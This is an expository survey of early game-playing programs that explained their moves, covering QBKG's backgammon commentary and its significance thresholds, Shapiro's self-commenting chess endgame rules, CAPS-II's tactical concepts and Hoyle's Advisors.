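The sign goes wrong only if the coefficient changes enough. In this example F falls from 6 to 5, so the contribution goes up only if the coefficient rises by more than 20%, from 2 to above 2.4. Berliner chose coefficients that hardly change during a single play, so for most pairs of moves the concept's own difference should have the same sign as its contribution. The risk is greatest with a play that changes the character of the game, such as one that gives up most of the contact between the two sides, and players are especially likely to want such a play explained.

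Berliner's frozen variables would remove the problem, but with the drawback he had already noted. If A is the same for every candidate, the difference becomes A × ΔF, which has the same sign as the change in the concept whenever A is positive.

Klein's formula also avoids the problem, because its weights are constants. But Klein saw that fixed weights can leave something unexplained. He asked whether delay is always the most important factor or should count for less in some circumstances, and he thought a convincing explanation had to state those circumstances. A method based on differences has trouble meeting this requirement. If a coefficient has the same value for both moves, its difference is zero, so the comparison doesn't highlight it even though it may have decided the choice. In the 5-1 position, the back game made safety count for less whichever play BKG made, so a list of differences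 would include the 8 points lost for safety but not the reason the loss was only 8.

### Interactions and what the paper leaves open

Mitri's more general criticism is that Berliner and Ackley's system does not seem to account for specific interactions between variables. He compares it with the signature tables in Samuel's checkers program, which hold a separate entry for each combination of a few coarse values. Such a table can record that two features are each good alone but bad together, which a sum can't do because each feature adds the same amount regardless of the others.

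Mitri's criticism goes a little too far as a description of SNAC, since a variable coefficient is itself an interaction, though a restricted one. He also says that Berliner represented context by dividing positions into classes, but that describes BKG before it used SNAC. His criticism applies better to explanation than to play. A table row identifies the combination that produced a value, so a program can print it as a reason. QBKG's tree spreads the effect of a combination over a product or several sums, and no concept in the tree represents that combination.

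Mitri's program, CEVAL, kept much of QBKG's design. It scored options with a hierarchy of features, changed the weights according to context, and turned scores into verbal ratings only after it had finished scoring. To handle interactions between features, Mitri let the builder attach advice to combinations of ratings. A builder who knew that a strong blockade often comes with a weak home board could write advice for that pair, and the program could print it even if the two scores cancelled out in the total. But the builder had to foresee each combination. Three features with five ratings each have 125 combinations, so a builder could write advice for only a small part of a large tree.

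In their four-page conference paper on QBKG, Berliner and Ackley demonstrated the program but did not measure how well it explained its moves. A longer Carnegie-Mellon report by Ackley and Berliner followed in about 1983. The conference paper does not give the whole tree with its formulas, so a reader can't rebuild the program or estimate how often large differences cancelled. It is also unclear from the paper how the commentary treated a coefficient that differed between two moves. Slowly changing coefficients and a careful grouping of concepts would have made such cancellations and coefficient differences less frequent, but would not have ruled them out.

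## Turning numerical differences into words

When QBKG found a concept on which two moves differed, it had to express the size of the difference in English. It sorted differences into six significance classes, which ran from "not significantly" to "vastly" and included "slightly" and "somewhat". The program left out differences in the lowest class.

The same number can belong in different classes depending on the context. Berliner and Ackley give the example of ten feet, which matters in a person's distance from the ground but not in his distance from the moon. In backgammon, suppose one play exposes a blot to ten more rolls than another. If the opponent has made five of the six points in his home board, the hit piece may wait many turns to re-enter, and those ten rolls may decide the game. If his home board is nearly empty, the player who is hit loses little more than ground.

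QBKG used a goodness metric, the size of difference that counts as significant at a given place in the concept tree, because it could not use one list of sizes for every concept and every position.

### Passing the metric down the tree

QBKG started with a metric for Heur, the single value at the top, and worked out the others from it. In Berliner and Ackley's example, a difference in Heur of less than 10 is not significant, and a difference between 10 and 20 counts as "somewhat". Suppose that Heur includes a concept C with a coefficient of 3:

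Heur = 3C + other terms

If two moves differ only in C, then ΔHeur = 3 × ΔC. C therefore has to change by 10/3 (about 3.33) to change Heur by 10, and by 20/3 (about 6.67) to change it by 20. These two values become the thresholds for C. The example omits "slightly", which falls between "not significantly" and "somewhat", so it shows how the thresholds are calculated but not the program's full scale.

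The general rule is to divide the parent's threshold by the coefficient that connects the concept to its parent:

threshold for concept = threshold for parent / coefficient

Two levels down, the program divides by both coefficients. An invented continuation of the example shows how this takes account of context. Let C be the safety of White's pieces, and let each roll that hits a blot lower C by half a point. The table compares a position in which being hit is costly with one in which it is not:

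| | A hit is costly | A hit costs little |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of safety | 3 | 1 |
| Smallest significant difference in safety | 3.33 | 10 |
| Smallest significant difference in hitting rolls | 6.67 | 20 |
| Change in Heur from ten extra hitting rolls | 15 | 5 |
| Class | "somewhat" | "not significantly" |

Ten extra hitting rolls are worth mentioning in the first position but not in the second. The builder doesn't need separate thresholds for the two positions, because the coefficients that guide the choice of move also adjust the wording. If he later changes a weight, the thresholds below it change too. Hand-set thresholds for each concept would gradually have stopped matching the evaluation function.

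The rule assumes the coefficient is the same for both moves. If it is 3 after one move and 2 after the other, the rule gives thresholds of 3.33 and 5, so a difference of 4 is significant by the first threshold but not the second.

### Where the first threshold comes from

All these thresholds depend on the one for Heur, which the program could not calculate in the same way. Heur only had to rank the moves available for a given roll, so ten points of Heur could correspond to more games won in one position than in another.

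For example, in the 5-1 position, BKG's best two plays scored 687 and 682. If Berliner had rescaled the evaluation function so that every play in that position scored twice as much, BKG would have made the same move. But the gap would have grown from 5 to 10, and on the scale above the wording would have changed from "not significantly" to "somewhat". Tuning a program until it picks the right moves cannot show which scale is correct, because both scales rank the moves identically. BKG also used its evaluation function to decide when to double the stakes, and those decisions do depend on the value itself.

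For this reason, Berliner and Ackley used rules of thumb to decide how large a difference in Heur had to be to count as significant. They would have preferred a scale of expected points, on which a given difference means the same in every position, but QBKG did not have one.

Chess has a rough common unit in the pawn. Berliner noted that chess masters can agree that an attack is worth, say, two pawns. In the final stage of backgammon, the natural unit is the expected number of rolls needed to take all the pieces off the board, which one of Berliner's students had calculated for 54,000 positions. But the middle of a backgammon game, where most of the interesting explanations were needed, had no such unit.

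The missing scale matters because a move can be clearly better without making much difference. When Berliner analyzed the match against Villa, he wrote that most of BKG's bad moves were "bad in a technical sense only", meaning that a clearly better move existed but would hardly have changed the probable outcome. A player would want to know whether his mistake was of this kind or a more serious one, and he could not work that out from a difference in Heur.

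Later programs do have the scale. GNU Backgammon, a free program, gives each position an equity, which is the number of points a player can expect to win. It labels a weak move by the equity the move gives up. In *Settings Analysis*, a reply to a user, the developer Thyssen (2002) explained that by default a loss of 0.04 is "doubtful", 0.08 is "bad" and 0.16 is "very bad". Users can change these limits, according to GNU Backgammon's *Analysis settings*.

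The chess site Chess.com uses six grades, as QBKG did. Its help page, *How are moves classified*, defines them by the loss in expected points:

| Grade | Expected points lost |
|---|---|
| Best | 0 |
| Excellent | up to 0.02 |
| Good | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| Inaccuracy | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Mistake | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Blunder | 0.20 or more |

Expected points make the grades comparable from one position to the next, but someone still has to choose the borders between grades. The corrections to Fortuitous Press' textbook *Backgammon Boot Camp* show a border set by judgment. Ten errors in the book seemed important enough to need additions to the text, and these turned out to be the ones that lost 0.04 expected points or more. GNU Backgammon uses the same limit for a doubtful move, though the agreement may reflect a habit among backgammon players more than anything in the game.

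These modern grades also give less detail than QBKG's. They describe the loss from a move as a whole, so one threshold per grade is enough. From a label such as "bad", a player can learn how much he lost by the move, but not whether the problem is his blockade or his exposed pieces. QBKG applied its classes to every concept in the tree, so it needed a way to pass the metric down.

### Sharp borders in the wording

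Berliner built SNAC to get rid of sharp borders, and QBKG's wording brought them back. In the example with a coefficient of 3, four differences in C would come out as follows:

| Difference in C | Effect on Heur | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 9.9 | "not significantly" (left out) |
| 3.4 | 10.2 | "somewhat" |
| 6.6 | 19.8 | "somewhat" |
| 6.7 | 20.1 | the next class up |

The program mentions a difference of 3.4 but not one of 3.3, which is almost the same size. It also uses the same word for 3.4 and 6.6, although 6.6 is nearly twice as large.

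Berliner had objected to dividing quantities into categories too early, but QBKG did this at the last possible step, after it had scored the moves. The words therefore could not affect its choice of move or cause a blemish effect. English also has only a limited number of words for degrees, and a player who asks for advice does not want the advantage of his blockade expressed as a number such as 3.4.

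But the jumps can still mislead the person reading the explanation. A student who gets a reason for one position but not for a nearly identical one may look for a difference on the board that isn't there. He may also apply the words as rules in his own games, which would leave him with the all-or-none knowledge that SNAC was supposed to avoid.

The lowest border causes the most trouble because it affects the choice of topics as well as the choice of adverb. QBKG went down through the tree until it found more than one significant difference. Suppose that the threshold for significance is 5 points, and that the better move is 25 points ahead in contact and 4.9 points behind in the race. The program leaves out the race, goes down to the parts of contact, and describes blocking and safety. If the deficit in the race is 5.1 points instead, the program finds two significant differences at the higher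 level, so it describes contact and the race and may not mention blocking until the user asks.

One remedy is to print the number next to the word, so a reader can see when a label only just applies. GNU Backgammon does this by listing how far each move's equity, or expected points, falls below that of the best move. This works because players understand expected points, whereas only the people who built the program would have understood a difference of 10.2 in Heur.

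### White to play 6-1

Berliner and Ackley's published example lets readers compare QBKG's commentary on a position with that of Tim Holland, a three-time world champion. The position comes from Holland's 1974 book, and Berliner had already tested BKG on problems from it.

White is far ahead. He has made every point in his home board except the 1 point, with single pieces on the 7 and 8 points and two on the 13 point. One black piece has been hit and must re-enter. Another is alone on White's 1 point, the only point where a black piece can enter, so Black needs to roll a 1.

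White has rolled a 6 and a 1. Move 1 is 8/1*, where the asterisk means the piece hits the black blot on the 1 point. Move 2 is 13/7, 8/7, which makes the 7 point and gives White a complete blockade of six points in a row.

In *Position 37, page 65*, Holland first gives the answer, which is to hit, and then the reason, which is that White must keep Black from making the 1 point. If White makes the 7 point instead, any 1 gives Black the 1 point, which happens on 11 rolls out of 36 and leaves him with a position he can still win. After the hit, Black has two pieces waiting to re-enter and needs a double 1 to make the point. Holland acknowledges that Black may hit White's new blot on the 1 point, but says White will have no difficulty re-entering. The explanation ends with a plan to keep hitting on that point until one side makes it.

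QBKG also preferred the hit, and its commentary stated that there was "nothing to recommend Move 2". But Move 2 is much safer on the next roll. Black can hit White with only one of the 36 possible rolls, compared with 11 after Move 1. After Move 1, any roll containing a 1 hits White's blot on the 1 point. After Move 2, White's only blot is on the 13 point, next to five black pieces on the 12 point. Black needs a double 1 to hit it, using one 1 to re-enter and another to hit.

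Set beside Holland's figures, the counts are symmetrical:

| Play | Rolls that hit White | Rolls that give Black the 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1: 8/1* | 11 | 1 |
| Move 2: 13/7, 8/7 | 1 | 11 |

Each move is better by ten rolls on one count and worse by ten on the other, so the choice depends on how much each event matters. Holland's explanation is mainly about this. Black's point would be a lasting asset, because he could wait there for a chance to hit while White brings his pieces home. Being hit would be a small setback for White, because Black has made only one point in his home board and White would fail to re-enter only with a double 6.

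The evaluation function also gave little weight to being hit here, or it would not have scored the hit higher, but the English explanation left this out. When the coefficient on safety is small, a difference in hitting rolls must be larger to count as significant. With the invented numbers above, ten extra rolls are worth 5 points of Heur when being hit matters little, and the threshold is 10, so the program puts safety in the lowest class and leaves it out. Once every advantage of Move 2 has been left out this way, the program prints its sentence for an empty list. That sentence lacks the word "significant", so it contradicts the program's own count of hitting rolls. "Nothing significant to recommend Move 2" would have been accurate.

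A student who chose Move 2 would probably have done so because it was safer or completed the six-point blockade. According to the commentary, neither is a reason to choose it. Holland admits the risk of the hit and explains why White can accept it, so the student learns something he can use in another position. To do the same, QBKG would have had to report the small coefficient as well as the differences.

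Holland's authority does not prove that the hit is right. Berliner himself complained that the answers in backgammon books were "quite often wrong", and the website Backgammon Galore, on its page about *Better Backgammon*, calls the book's advice generally sound but recommends checking it against computer rollouts. A rollout plays a position out many times and averages the results. Tom Keith's 2013 rollout of this position, which appears below Holland's text, used 1,296 games and ranked 8/1* first:

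| Play | Equity | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8/1* | 1.7705 | – |
| 7/1*, 2/1 | 1.7504 | 0.0201 |
| 7/1*, 6/5 | 1.7278 | 0.0427 |

All three plays hit. The list does not include Move 2, making the 7 point, so the rollout supports the hit but does not show how much worse Move 2 is. Under GNU Backgammon's default limits, the second play would get no label and the third would be "doubtful", exceeding the limit by only 0.0027 points.

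Holland's explanation mentions only Black's chance of winning the game, but the rollout suggests another reason. After 8/1*, White wins about 95% of the games and wins a gammon in about 89%. Most of what White stands to lose may therefore be the second point for a gammon, since Black could probably avoid the gammon more often if he held the 1 point. Human explanations are selective too, so an expert's account of a position is an imperfect standard for judging a program's.

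### How often the commentary made sense

Berliner and Ackley reported one overall result: QBKG produced cogent commentary on about 70% of randomly chosen positions. They did not report how many positions they tried, who judged the commentary, or whether any players used it.

Testing more positions gives a much more precise estimate of how often the comments are cogent. If 14 out of 20 comments were cogent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. With 140 out of 200, the range would be about 63% to 76%.

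The choice of judges matters as well, because sensible-sounding commentary can be wrong in ways that only a strong player would notice. Berliner had run into this problem when he gave BKG the 80 unforced decisions Villa had faced in their match. The program disagreed with Villa on 29 of them. Berliner thought one of its choices clearly better and seven clearly worse, but wrote that judging the other 21 would need better players than himself. If he could not tell which of two moves was right, he could hardly have judged a reason for preferring one.

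"Cogent" is also a lenient standard. The 6-1 commentary favors the correct move, and a reader might well have called it cogent despite its false statement about Move 2. Berliner had said he wanted a teaching program, and a better test of one would have been whether players made fewer mistakes after reading its commentary.

QBKG had one known weakness, in its comments on moves that start a pure race. The likely cause is that safety and blockade matter after one of the two moves being compared but not after the other. The program can still subtract the two blockade values and report that the racing move is "vastly" worse at blocking, which would be true but irrelevant, because a player who has started a race no longer needs a blockade.

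SNAC had removed the border between racing and contact positions. Choosing a move requires only that the total scores be comparable, but explaining the choice also requires that the parts of those scores be comparable, which smoothness does not guarantee.

### The conversation Berliner had imagined

In 1980, two years before the QBKG paper, Berliner sketched a broader kind of explanation. In his imagined dialogue, a user asks six questions: what stage the game is in, what his advantage consists of, what he should try to do, what the program means by a blockade, what a blockade depends on, and how strong his own blockade is. None of these questions is about a particular move, whereas QBKG's published commentary explained why one move was better than another.

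For a program with this kind of evaluation function, comparing two moves was easier than grading a single feature of a position. To give the imagined answer to the last question, that the blockade is "moderately strong", a program needs to know what an ordinary blockade is worth across many positions. QBKG's classes described differences, so they required only two positions reached from the same roll, which the same function had scored with nearly the same coefficients.

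The concept tree could have supplied some of the other answers. The imagined program explains that a blockade depends on how many men are in front of a set of made points and how hard those points are to pass, which is close to a list of the items below a concept in the tree. To define "blockade", a program would need only a sentence that its builder had written in advance. One of the application coefficients could indicate the stage of the game. To describe the user's advantage, a program could compare the two sides of one position instead of two moves.

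The imagined answers do not quite fit together. The program first tells the user that he is winning and already taking his men off the board. Two questions later, it advises him to lift his blockade and "try to get your men home safely". The rules require all his men to be home before he can take any off, so the two answers agree only if one of his men has since been hit. Each answer is plausible by itself, but a program that composes its answers separately must also check that they are consistent.

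The advice to lift the blockade and go home is also the hardest to produce from an evaluation function, because it describes a plan that takes several turns, with each step preparing the next. QBKG's tree scored the position after each candidate move, and its coefficients could give a blockade less weight as the race became more important. The program would then begin to dismantle the blockade one move at a time, without representing the plan those moves carried out.

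## Reasons taken from rules, plans and named advisers

QBKG calculated in numbers and then translated them into words. Other researchers built programs from parts that already had names in the game, such as "double attack" or "the king is in check". When one of these parts determines a decision, its name is most of the explanation, so the builder doesn't need a scale for turning numbers into adverbs. But someone has to find a set of named parts that covers the game, and this proved laborious even for chess positions with four pieces.

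### Michie's argument for readable knowledge

Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, thought a program's knowledge should be in a form that people can follow and check. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, counted a program as an expert system only if it could explain its decisions in terms that a human expert could relate to. He accepted that a program without this ability might be very valuable, but he classed it with automatic control and other kinds of software. He called the fit between machine and human knowledge the "human window", a phrase he used in the subtitle of *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning. II* (Michie, 1982).

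Alen Shapiro, who did his doctorate on one of Michie's projects, gave a practical reason for wanting this fit. In *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, Shapiro (1983) recounts the case of a Hoogovens steel mill where output fell abruptly in 1975, after the company installed automatic controls. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand the control programs, so they stepped in only when something was clearly going wrong. Their late interventions reduced output to below that of mills with traditional controls. The study recommended displays that would show the state of the process and help operators understand the automation's decisions.

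Michie doubted that experts could supply readable knowledge just by stating it. He reported tests at his laboratory showing that the more complex a skill is, the less of it the expert can put into words. But experts can still teach by example, so he favored induction, in which a program works out general rules from cases that already have answers.

Michie's best evidence came from a project on soybean diseases at the University of Illinois. A plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen, wrote rules for diagnosing 19 diseases, and they were right on 83% of 376 new cases. After much work on the rules, he raised this to 93%. Rules that a program had induced from 307 earlier cases got all but one of the new cases right, and Jacobsen adopted them as his own reference material. Michie concluded that readable rules are worth having even if nobody runs them on a computer. Shapiro, however, called the transparency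 of these rules reasonable but not ideal.

### One endgame in nine small trees

Shapiro tested the idea on a chess endgame in which White has a king and a pawn and Black has a king and a rook. The pawn stands on a7, one step from becoming a queen. White is to move, and the program must decide whether White can force a win. There are 209,718 legal positions of this kind. Shapiro knew of no earlier account of how to judge them, and the chess masters he consulted thought nobody could write one unaided.

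A computer can settle all these positions by working backwards from the ones whose result is already clear and storing each result in a table. The table gives the right answer without any reasons. Shapiro wanted rules that were just as accurate but also "brain-compatible", meaning that a person could understand them and apply them mentally to any position.

Shapiro started with ID3, an induction program by Ross Quinlan. The user gives ID3 a list of examples, each described by a fixed set of attributes and labeled with the correct answer. From a few of these, ID3 builds a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an answer. It then looks for other examples that the tree gets wrong, adds some of them and rebuilds the tree, repeating this until the tree gets none wrong. Shapiro illustrates this with a tree for deciding whether to use an umbrella. If the weather is dry or blustery,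 the answer is no. If it is wet, the tree tests whether the person is sheltered and, if not, whether he is already soaked. The answer is yes only if he is neither.

For harder problems, ID3 tends to produce a large tree that gives correct answers but is hard for a person to understand. Shapiro's remedy was structured induction. An expert first divides the problem into named subproblems, then keeps dividing those until a programmer can code each remaining part directly. The expert then supplies examples for one subproblem at a time, starting at the bottom, and ID3 builds a small tree for each. A finished tree becomes a single test in the tree above it. Shapiro limited each tree to seven attributes and tried to keep the code for each attribute to one screen.

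The finished program had nine trees on four levels. The top one asks five questions in order and stops as soon as one of them gets a yes:

| Question | Verdict if yes | Positions decided |
|---|---|---|
| Can White capture the rook safely? | Won | 21,391 |
| Can Black exploit a delay in promoting the pawn? | Not won | 43,663 |
| Does Black control the promotion square? | Not won | 36,081 |
| Is White in stalemate? | Not won | 48 |
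| Does Black have a good delayed skewer? | Not won | 101 |
| None of these | Won | 108,434 |

A skewer attacks two pieces along a line, forcing the front one to move and expose the one behind. In a delayed skewer, Black needs an extra check to set this up.

Most wins therefore rest on five answers of "no". This resembles QBKG's false statement that there was nothing to recommend a move, but Shapiro's program had no threshold of significance that could hide a difference. Its finished rules gave the right verdict in every position, so its list of Black's defenses was complete for this endgame. Showing that each defense failed was therefore enough to establish a win.

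It took four person-weeks to get the rules more than 99% right, and another six to find most of the remaining errors. In this second period Danny Kopec, a US National Master and former Scottish champion, supplied groups of examples chosen to break the rules:

| Stage | Examples supplied so far | Positions judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1,918 |
| 2 | 181 | 227 |
| 3 | 261 | 69 |
| 4 | 364 | 15 |

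Shapiro counted these errors afterwards, because he did not have the full table of verdicts until the end of stage 4. Comparing the table with the rules also exposed a mistake in the table, which listed a position as won although White's only promising capture would stalemate Black.

### A commentary made of questions and answers

The program explained its verdicts by what Shapiro called self-commenting, an idea he credited to Michie. The builder attached an English question to each test and an English answer to each possible result. The program printed the question when a test began and the answer when it ended, indented to show how deep the test lay in the hierarchy.

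One of Shapiro's sample positions has White's king on g8, Black's king on c7 and Black's rook on d4. If White promotes a pawn to a queen on a8, Black moves the rook to d8, between the queen and the king, checking the king and attacking the queen. If the king moves, the rook takes the queen. If the queen takes the rook, Black's king recaptures, and only the two kings are left.

The program reached its verdict through 19 questions. The main ones, with the abbreviations written out and some of the wording simplified, were these:

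| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is this position won for White? | No |
| – Can White capture the rook safely? | No |
| – Does Black control the promotion square? | No |
| – Is White in stalemate? | No |
| – Is there a good delayed skewer? | No |
| – Is there a delay to promotion? | Yes |
| – – Because of a threatened checkmate? | No |
| – – Because White's king is on a8? | No |
| – – Because White's king is in check? | No |
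| – – Because of a double attack? | Yes |
| – – – Is White's king on an edge, but not on a8? | Yes |
| – – – Is Black's king in the way? | No |
| – – – Would the new queen attack Black's king? | No |
| – – – Does either king control the intersect point? | Yes, Black's does |

The intersect point, here d8, is the square from which the rook will attack. A reader who knows this can reconstruct the whole defense from the last few lines.

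This output was meant for a reader, and it came directly from the decision process, since every line recorded a test that the program had just run. It was awkward to read because the program printed the opening question first and its answer last, with everything else in between. Shapiro therefore sketched two smoother versions. One turned each group of answers into a sentence of the form "seeing that ... it follows that ...", beginning with the most detailed facts. The other, which the computer scientist Ivan Bratko suggested, also left out tests that were not needed to predict the result. For the sample position, it goes from Black's control of d8 to the double attack, then to the delay in promotion, and then to the verdict.

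Shapiro proposed these versions as ways to process the output further, and asked Kopec to compare all three. Kopec liked the condensed version best and the original dialogue least. But he had helped develop the rules and already knew every concept in them, so his preference is weak evidence of what a student would understand.

The condensed version does not mention that White cannot safely capture the rook, although the same program classifies a position as won whenever White can. Shapiro recognized that a reader with a slightly different rule in mind might find the condensed version inadequate, and suggested letting such a reader switch to the full one.

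Self-commenting most clearly helped the builders. With the table of verdicts and the commentary, they corrected the last 15 errors in under two hours, because an expert could see at a glance which test had given the wrong answer. Similarly subtle errors had previously taken about twenty times as long to correct. Shapiro also rearranged the commentary into a manual for the endgame and thought it could be useful for teaching, but he did not report trying it on students. He and Michie later published a separate paper, *A Self-commenting Facility for Inductively Synthesised Endgame Expertise* (1986), according to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Alen Shapiro*.

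### Correct verdicts with poor reasons

The commentary could accurately describe how the program reached its answer and still give a poor reason for it. The experts had supplied a test for checkmate, but ID3 left it out of the top tree because other tests already classified those positions correctly. In one of them, White's king is on a1, Black's king is on a3 and Black's rook gives checkmate from h1. The program correctly classed the position as not won, but it did so because White's king was in check and this delayed the pawn, whereas a chess player would say that the game is over.

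No test of accuracy could have revealed this fault, because the verdict was right. Shapiro thought it vital that the program reach its verdicts for the correct reasons. He proposed letting experts impose conditions on the induced rules, such as requiring them to include the checkmate test.

The order of the tests can also mislead readers. When several tests in a row lead to the same verdict, the builder can rearrange them without changing any result. The question about a delay to promotion comes fifth at its level in the sample commentary, but second in the final top-level tree. Shapiro suggested putting the tests that settle the most positions first, for speed. A reader could therefore take the first "yes" as Black's most important resource when its test may have been placed early to save time.

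People wrote both the English text and the code beneath it, and nothing in the program checked that the two agreed. The test for whether the rook attacks a mating square safely is 41 lines long, but the reader sees only one question and one answer. If the code contained a mistake, the commentary would state something false about the board. The expert could spot the error by looking at the position, which is how the commentary helped with debugging, but a beginner might miss it.

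Shapiro's experiments also show how much the readable reasons depended on the expert's structure. Using the same basic attributes without any subproblems, ID3 could build a single tree that judged all 209,718 positions correctly. It needed 175 examples, compared with 61 for the structured version. The single tree took about 15.5% less computation to run, but it was hard for a person to follow. QBKG's explanations likewise depended on how its builder grouped concepts.

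The expert's structure was partly a matter of taste. Shapiro thought the delayed skewer probably belonged with the other delays to promotion, but Kopec preferred it as a separate question at the top, and it stayed there. The source of the examples also mattered. In an earlier experiment, on a king and pawn against a lone king, Shapiro took the correct answers from a table instead of from an expert. When a rule failed on some position, the builders often patched the code of an attribute until the answer came out right. The attributes became cumbersome, and Shapiro judged the result less understandable than the rules for the harder endgame. He did not test this judgment on other readers.

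### Duties, threats and blame in CAPS-II

Before he turned to backgammon, Berliner built CAPS-II, a chess program based on named tactical ideas, which he presented in *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974). The program dealt with tactics, the forcing sequences that win or lose material. Berliner accepted tree search for checking ideas but objected to using it to discover them, because the program then has to examine a huge number of pointless moves. CAPS-II was supposed to work out what was going on in a position before it searched.

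*A Representation and Some Mechanisms for a Problem Solving Chess Program* (Berliner, 1975) defines a function as a combination of a piece, a duty and a square, for example a knight that defends a pawn on e5. Other typical duties are attacking and pinning. Berliner's program uses a list of these functions to recognize several tactics that chess players have names for. One is overloading, in which carrying out one defensive duty prevents a piece from carrying out another. The program can also recognize moves that capture a defender, lure it to a different square or block the line along which it defends.

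CAPS-II used these ideas to score moves that looked bad at first sight, such as putting a piece where the opponent can take it. It calculated three quantities for the defending piece that would make the capture and took the largest:

redeeming value = max(overload, decoy / 2, distraction / 2)

Overload measures what the defender would leave unguarded elsewhere, decoy is the value of the defender itself, and distraction is the value of a capture that the defender would have to give up. In an invented example where overload is 5, decoy is 3 and distraction is 0, the redeeming value is 5, all of it from overload. Because the formula takes the largest term instead of the sum, a program could name one idea as the source of the score. This would not work for moves that looked sound, because CAPS-II scored those by adding the side effects to the move's original recommendation.

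The program also recorded its current goal. At each position in the search, it was in exactly one of six goal states, including attacking, defending a gain in material and getting out of check. The goal state determined which moves the program considered, so a reader who knew the state would know why it had ignored most of the legal moves. Ordinary search programs of the time could not provide this explanation.

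The Causality Facility in CAPS-II determined whether a move was responsible for a problem that the search found after it. Suppose that White moves a knight, and the search then finds that Black can win a rook with a fork, an attack on two pieces at once. An ordinary program marks the knight move as bad and tries the other moves on its list in turn, although the fork may work against nearly all of them. CAPS-II instead used a description of what had gone wrong to check whether the knight move was responsible. If it was not, the program looked specifically for moves that would deal with the fork. Berliner reported that this narrowed the search radically.

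These descriptions contain the material for a good explanation. They could support a causal statement such as "The knight move loses a rook, but so does anything else that doesn't stop the fork." QBKG could not have produced such a statement, because its evaluation function had no sequence of moves to describe. But Berliner designed the descriptions for the program's move generators and for drawing conclusions during the search. He presented the facility as a way to find remedies with less searching, not to inform a reader.

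CAPS-II also shows that such names can leave out much of a game. It considered only about 1.5 to 3 moves per position and regularly searched to ten plies, when the best programs of the day reached five. It solved some tactical problems that were too deep for those programs, but Berliner said it did not play good chess by the standards of the time. It lacked several tactical ideas and most of the positional knowledge needed for quiet play. When it found no promising tactic at the start of its search, it used a routine borrowed from another program, TECH, to order all the legal moves, then tried them one by one. In those positions, CAPS-II's vocabulary of duties and threats would have done little to explain the chosen move.

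### Hoyle's advisers

Susan Epstein's program Hoyle chose its moves by consulting procedures called Advisors, each representing one reason for making a move. In *Building a Worthy Opponent*, Epstein explains that an Advisor receives the current position, the legal moves and anything useful the program has learned from earlier games. It returns comments that each support or oppose a particular move with a stated strength. For example, the Advisor called Victory looks for a winning move, and Panic blocks the opponent's winning move. Enough Rope avoids blocking a square where the opponent could make a losing mistake.

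Hoyle's Advisors are arranged in tiers. The program consults those in the first tier in a fixed order, and if one of them can settle the choice, Hoyle makes that move without consulting any others. When the Advisor called Victory settles the choice, "this move wins" is therefore the complete reason for it.

Usually the first tier does not decide the move. Hoyle then consults the remaining Advisors in parallel and combines their comments, using weights that it learns separately for each game. This raises the same difficulties as QBKG's evaluation function. Suppose that one Advisor supports move A with strength 8 and move B with strength 4, while another gives them 3 and 9. If the first Advisor has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1, A wins by 19 to 17. If both have a weight of 2, B wins by 26 to 22. Naming the Advisors that favored the chosen move would not tell a player why they outweighed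 the others. The player would also need to know the weights and have some reason to trust them.

Some advisers' names also give better reasons for a move than others. Patsy favors moves that recreate the visual patterns of players who won or drew, and avoids those that recreate the patterns of players who lost. If Hoyle made a move because of Patsy, naming Patsy would be a faithful explanation, but resemblance to an earlier win is weak evidence that a move is right.

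Epstein had some evidence that people reason in similar terms. She and a colleague asked eight college students to think aloud while playing against programs that never made a mistake. The games were tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which three in a row loses, and a related game called achi. Afterwards the students rated 17 principles paraphrased from Hoyle's Advisors. The four more skilled players had mentioned most of the principles while playing. They used them more often than the weaker players did and valued them more highly, but they used Patsy and Defense less often.

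This supports the choice of vocabulary, at least for small games. The ratings alone would be weak evidence, because the researchers had supplied the list, but the recordings made during play contained the same principles. The study covered only eight players and three simple games, so it cannot show whether the vocabulary would suit chess or backgammon. It also did not test whether explanations in these terms help anyone play better.

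Epstein wanted a program that could discuss its play. She suggested it might begin with remarks such as "nice move" when the opponent chose the move it would have chosen, and that it would also need to demonstrate lines of play and highlight important squares. She described these as requirements for a worthy opponent, not as things Hoyle did. The comments that passed between Hoyle's Advisors and its decision procedure were strengths attached to moves. The program used them to choose its move, and another program could have put them into English.

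Hoyle later began to construct its own Advisors from patterns on the board. It started with shapes such as lines, squares and L's, and learned to associate their positions with wins and losses. These new Advisors improved its play in some small games, but they weaken the case for explaining a move by naming the Advisor responsible. A person chose the name "Victory" because it already meant something to players, but a learned pattern has no such name, so the program would have to show the pattern and explain why it matters.

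### How these programs compare with QBKG

The four programs did different jobs, so their results are not on one scale:

| Program | What it covered | How well it did | Source of its reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| QBKG | Whole games of backgammon | Its predecessor, BKG, beat the world champion in a short match | Differences in the evaluation function, printed as English |
| Shapiro's program | One chess endgame, with White to move | Correct verdicts in all 209,718 positions | Named tests, printed as questions and answers |
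| CAPS-II | Chess tactics | Solved deep problems but played full games poorly | Duties, goals and causes, used to guide the search |
| Hoyle | Board games with fairly small game trees | Learned 18 games to expert level | Advisors' comments, used to choose moves |

Hoyle played a wide range of games, but all were much smaller than chess. Epstein writes in *Game Playing* that its largest game had several billion states, while she estimates 10¹²⁰ for chess. Shapiro's perfect score was for correct verdicts, whereas QBKG's 70% was for cogent commentary. The checkmate example shows that a program can give correct verdicts without always giving cogent commentary.

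Shapiro's program could explain why a position was not won, but it did not choose moves. Its rules apply only when White is to move, so they cannot be used to judge the position that a White move produces. The program could not explain why one move should be chosen over another, which QBKG was built to do.

The all-or-none rules in Shapiro's program suited this endgame, because White either can force a win or cannot. Berliner's objection to sharp borders therefore does not apply, and the program needed no words like "somewhat". In the middle of a backgammon game, by contrast, most moves leave both sides with a chance of winning, so a program has to show how much better one chance is than another.

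Structured induction also needs an expert who can divide the problem into parts and judge the examples correctly. Shapiro suggested the endgame of king, rook and pawn against king and rook as the next test. The endgame scholar John Roycroft had assured him that even the greatest experts could not explain what they knew about it or judge its positions reliably.

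## Chess annotation programs that explained by showing variations

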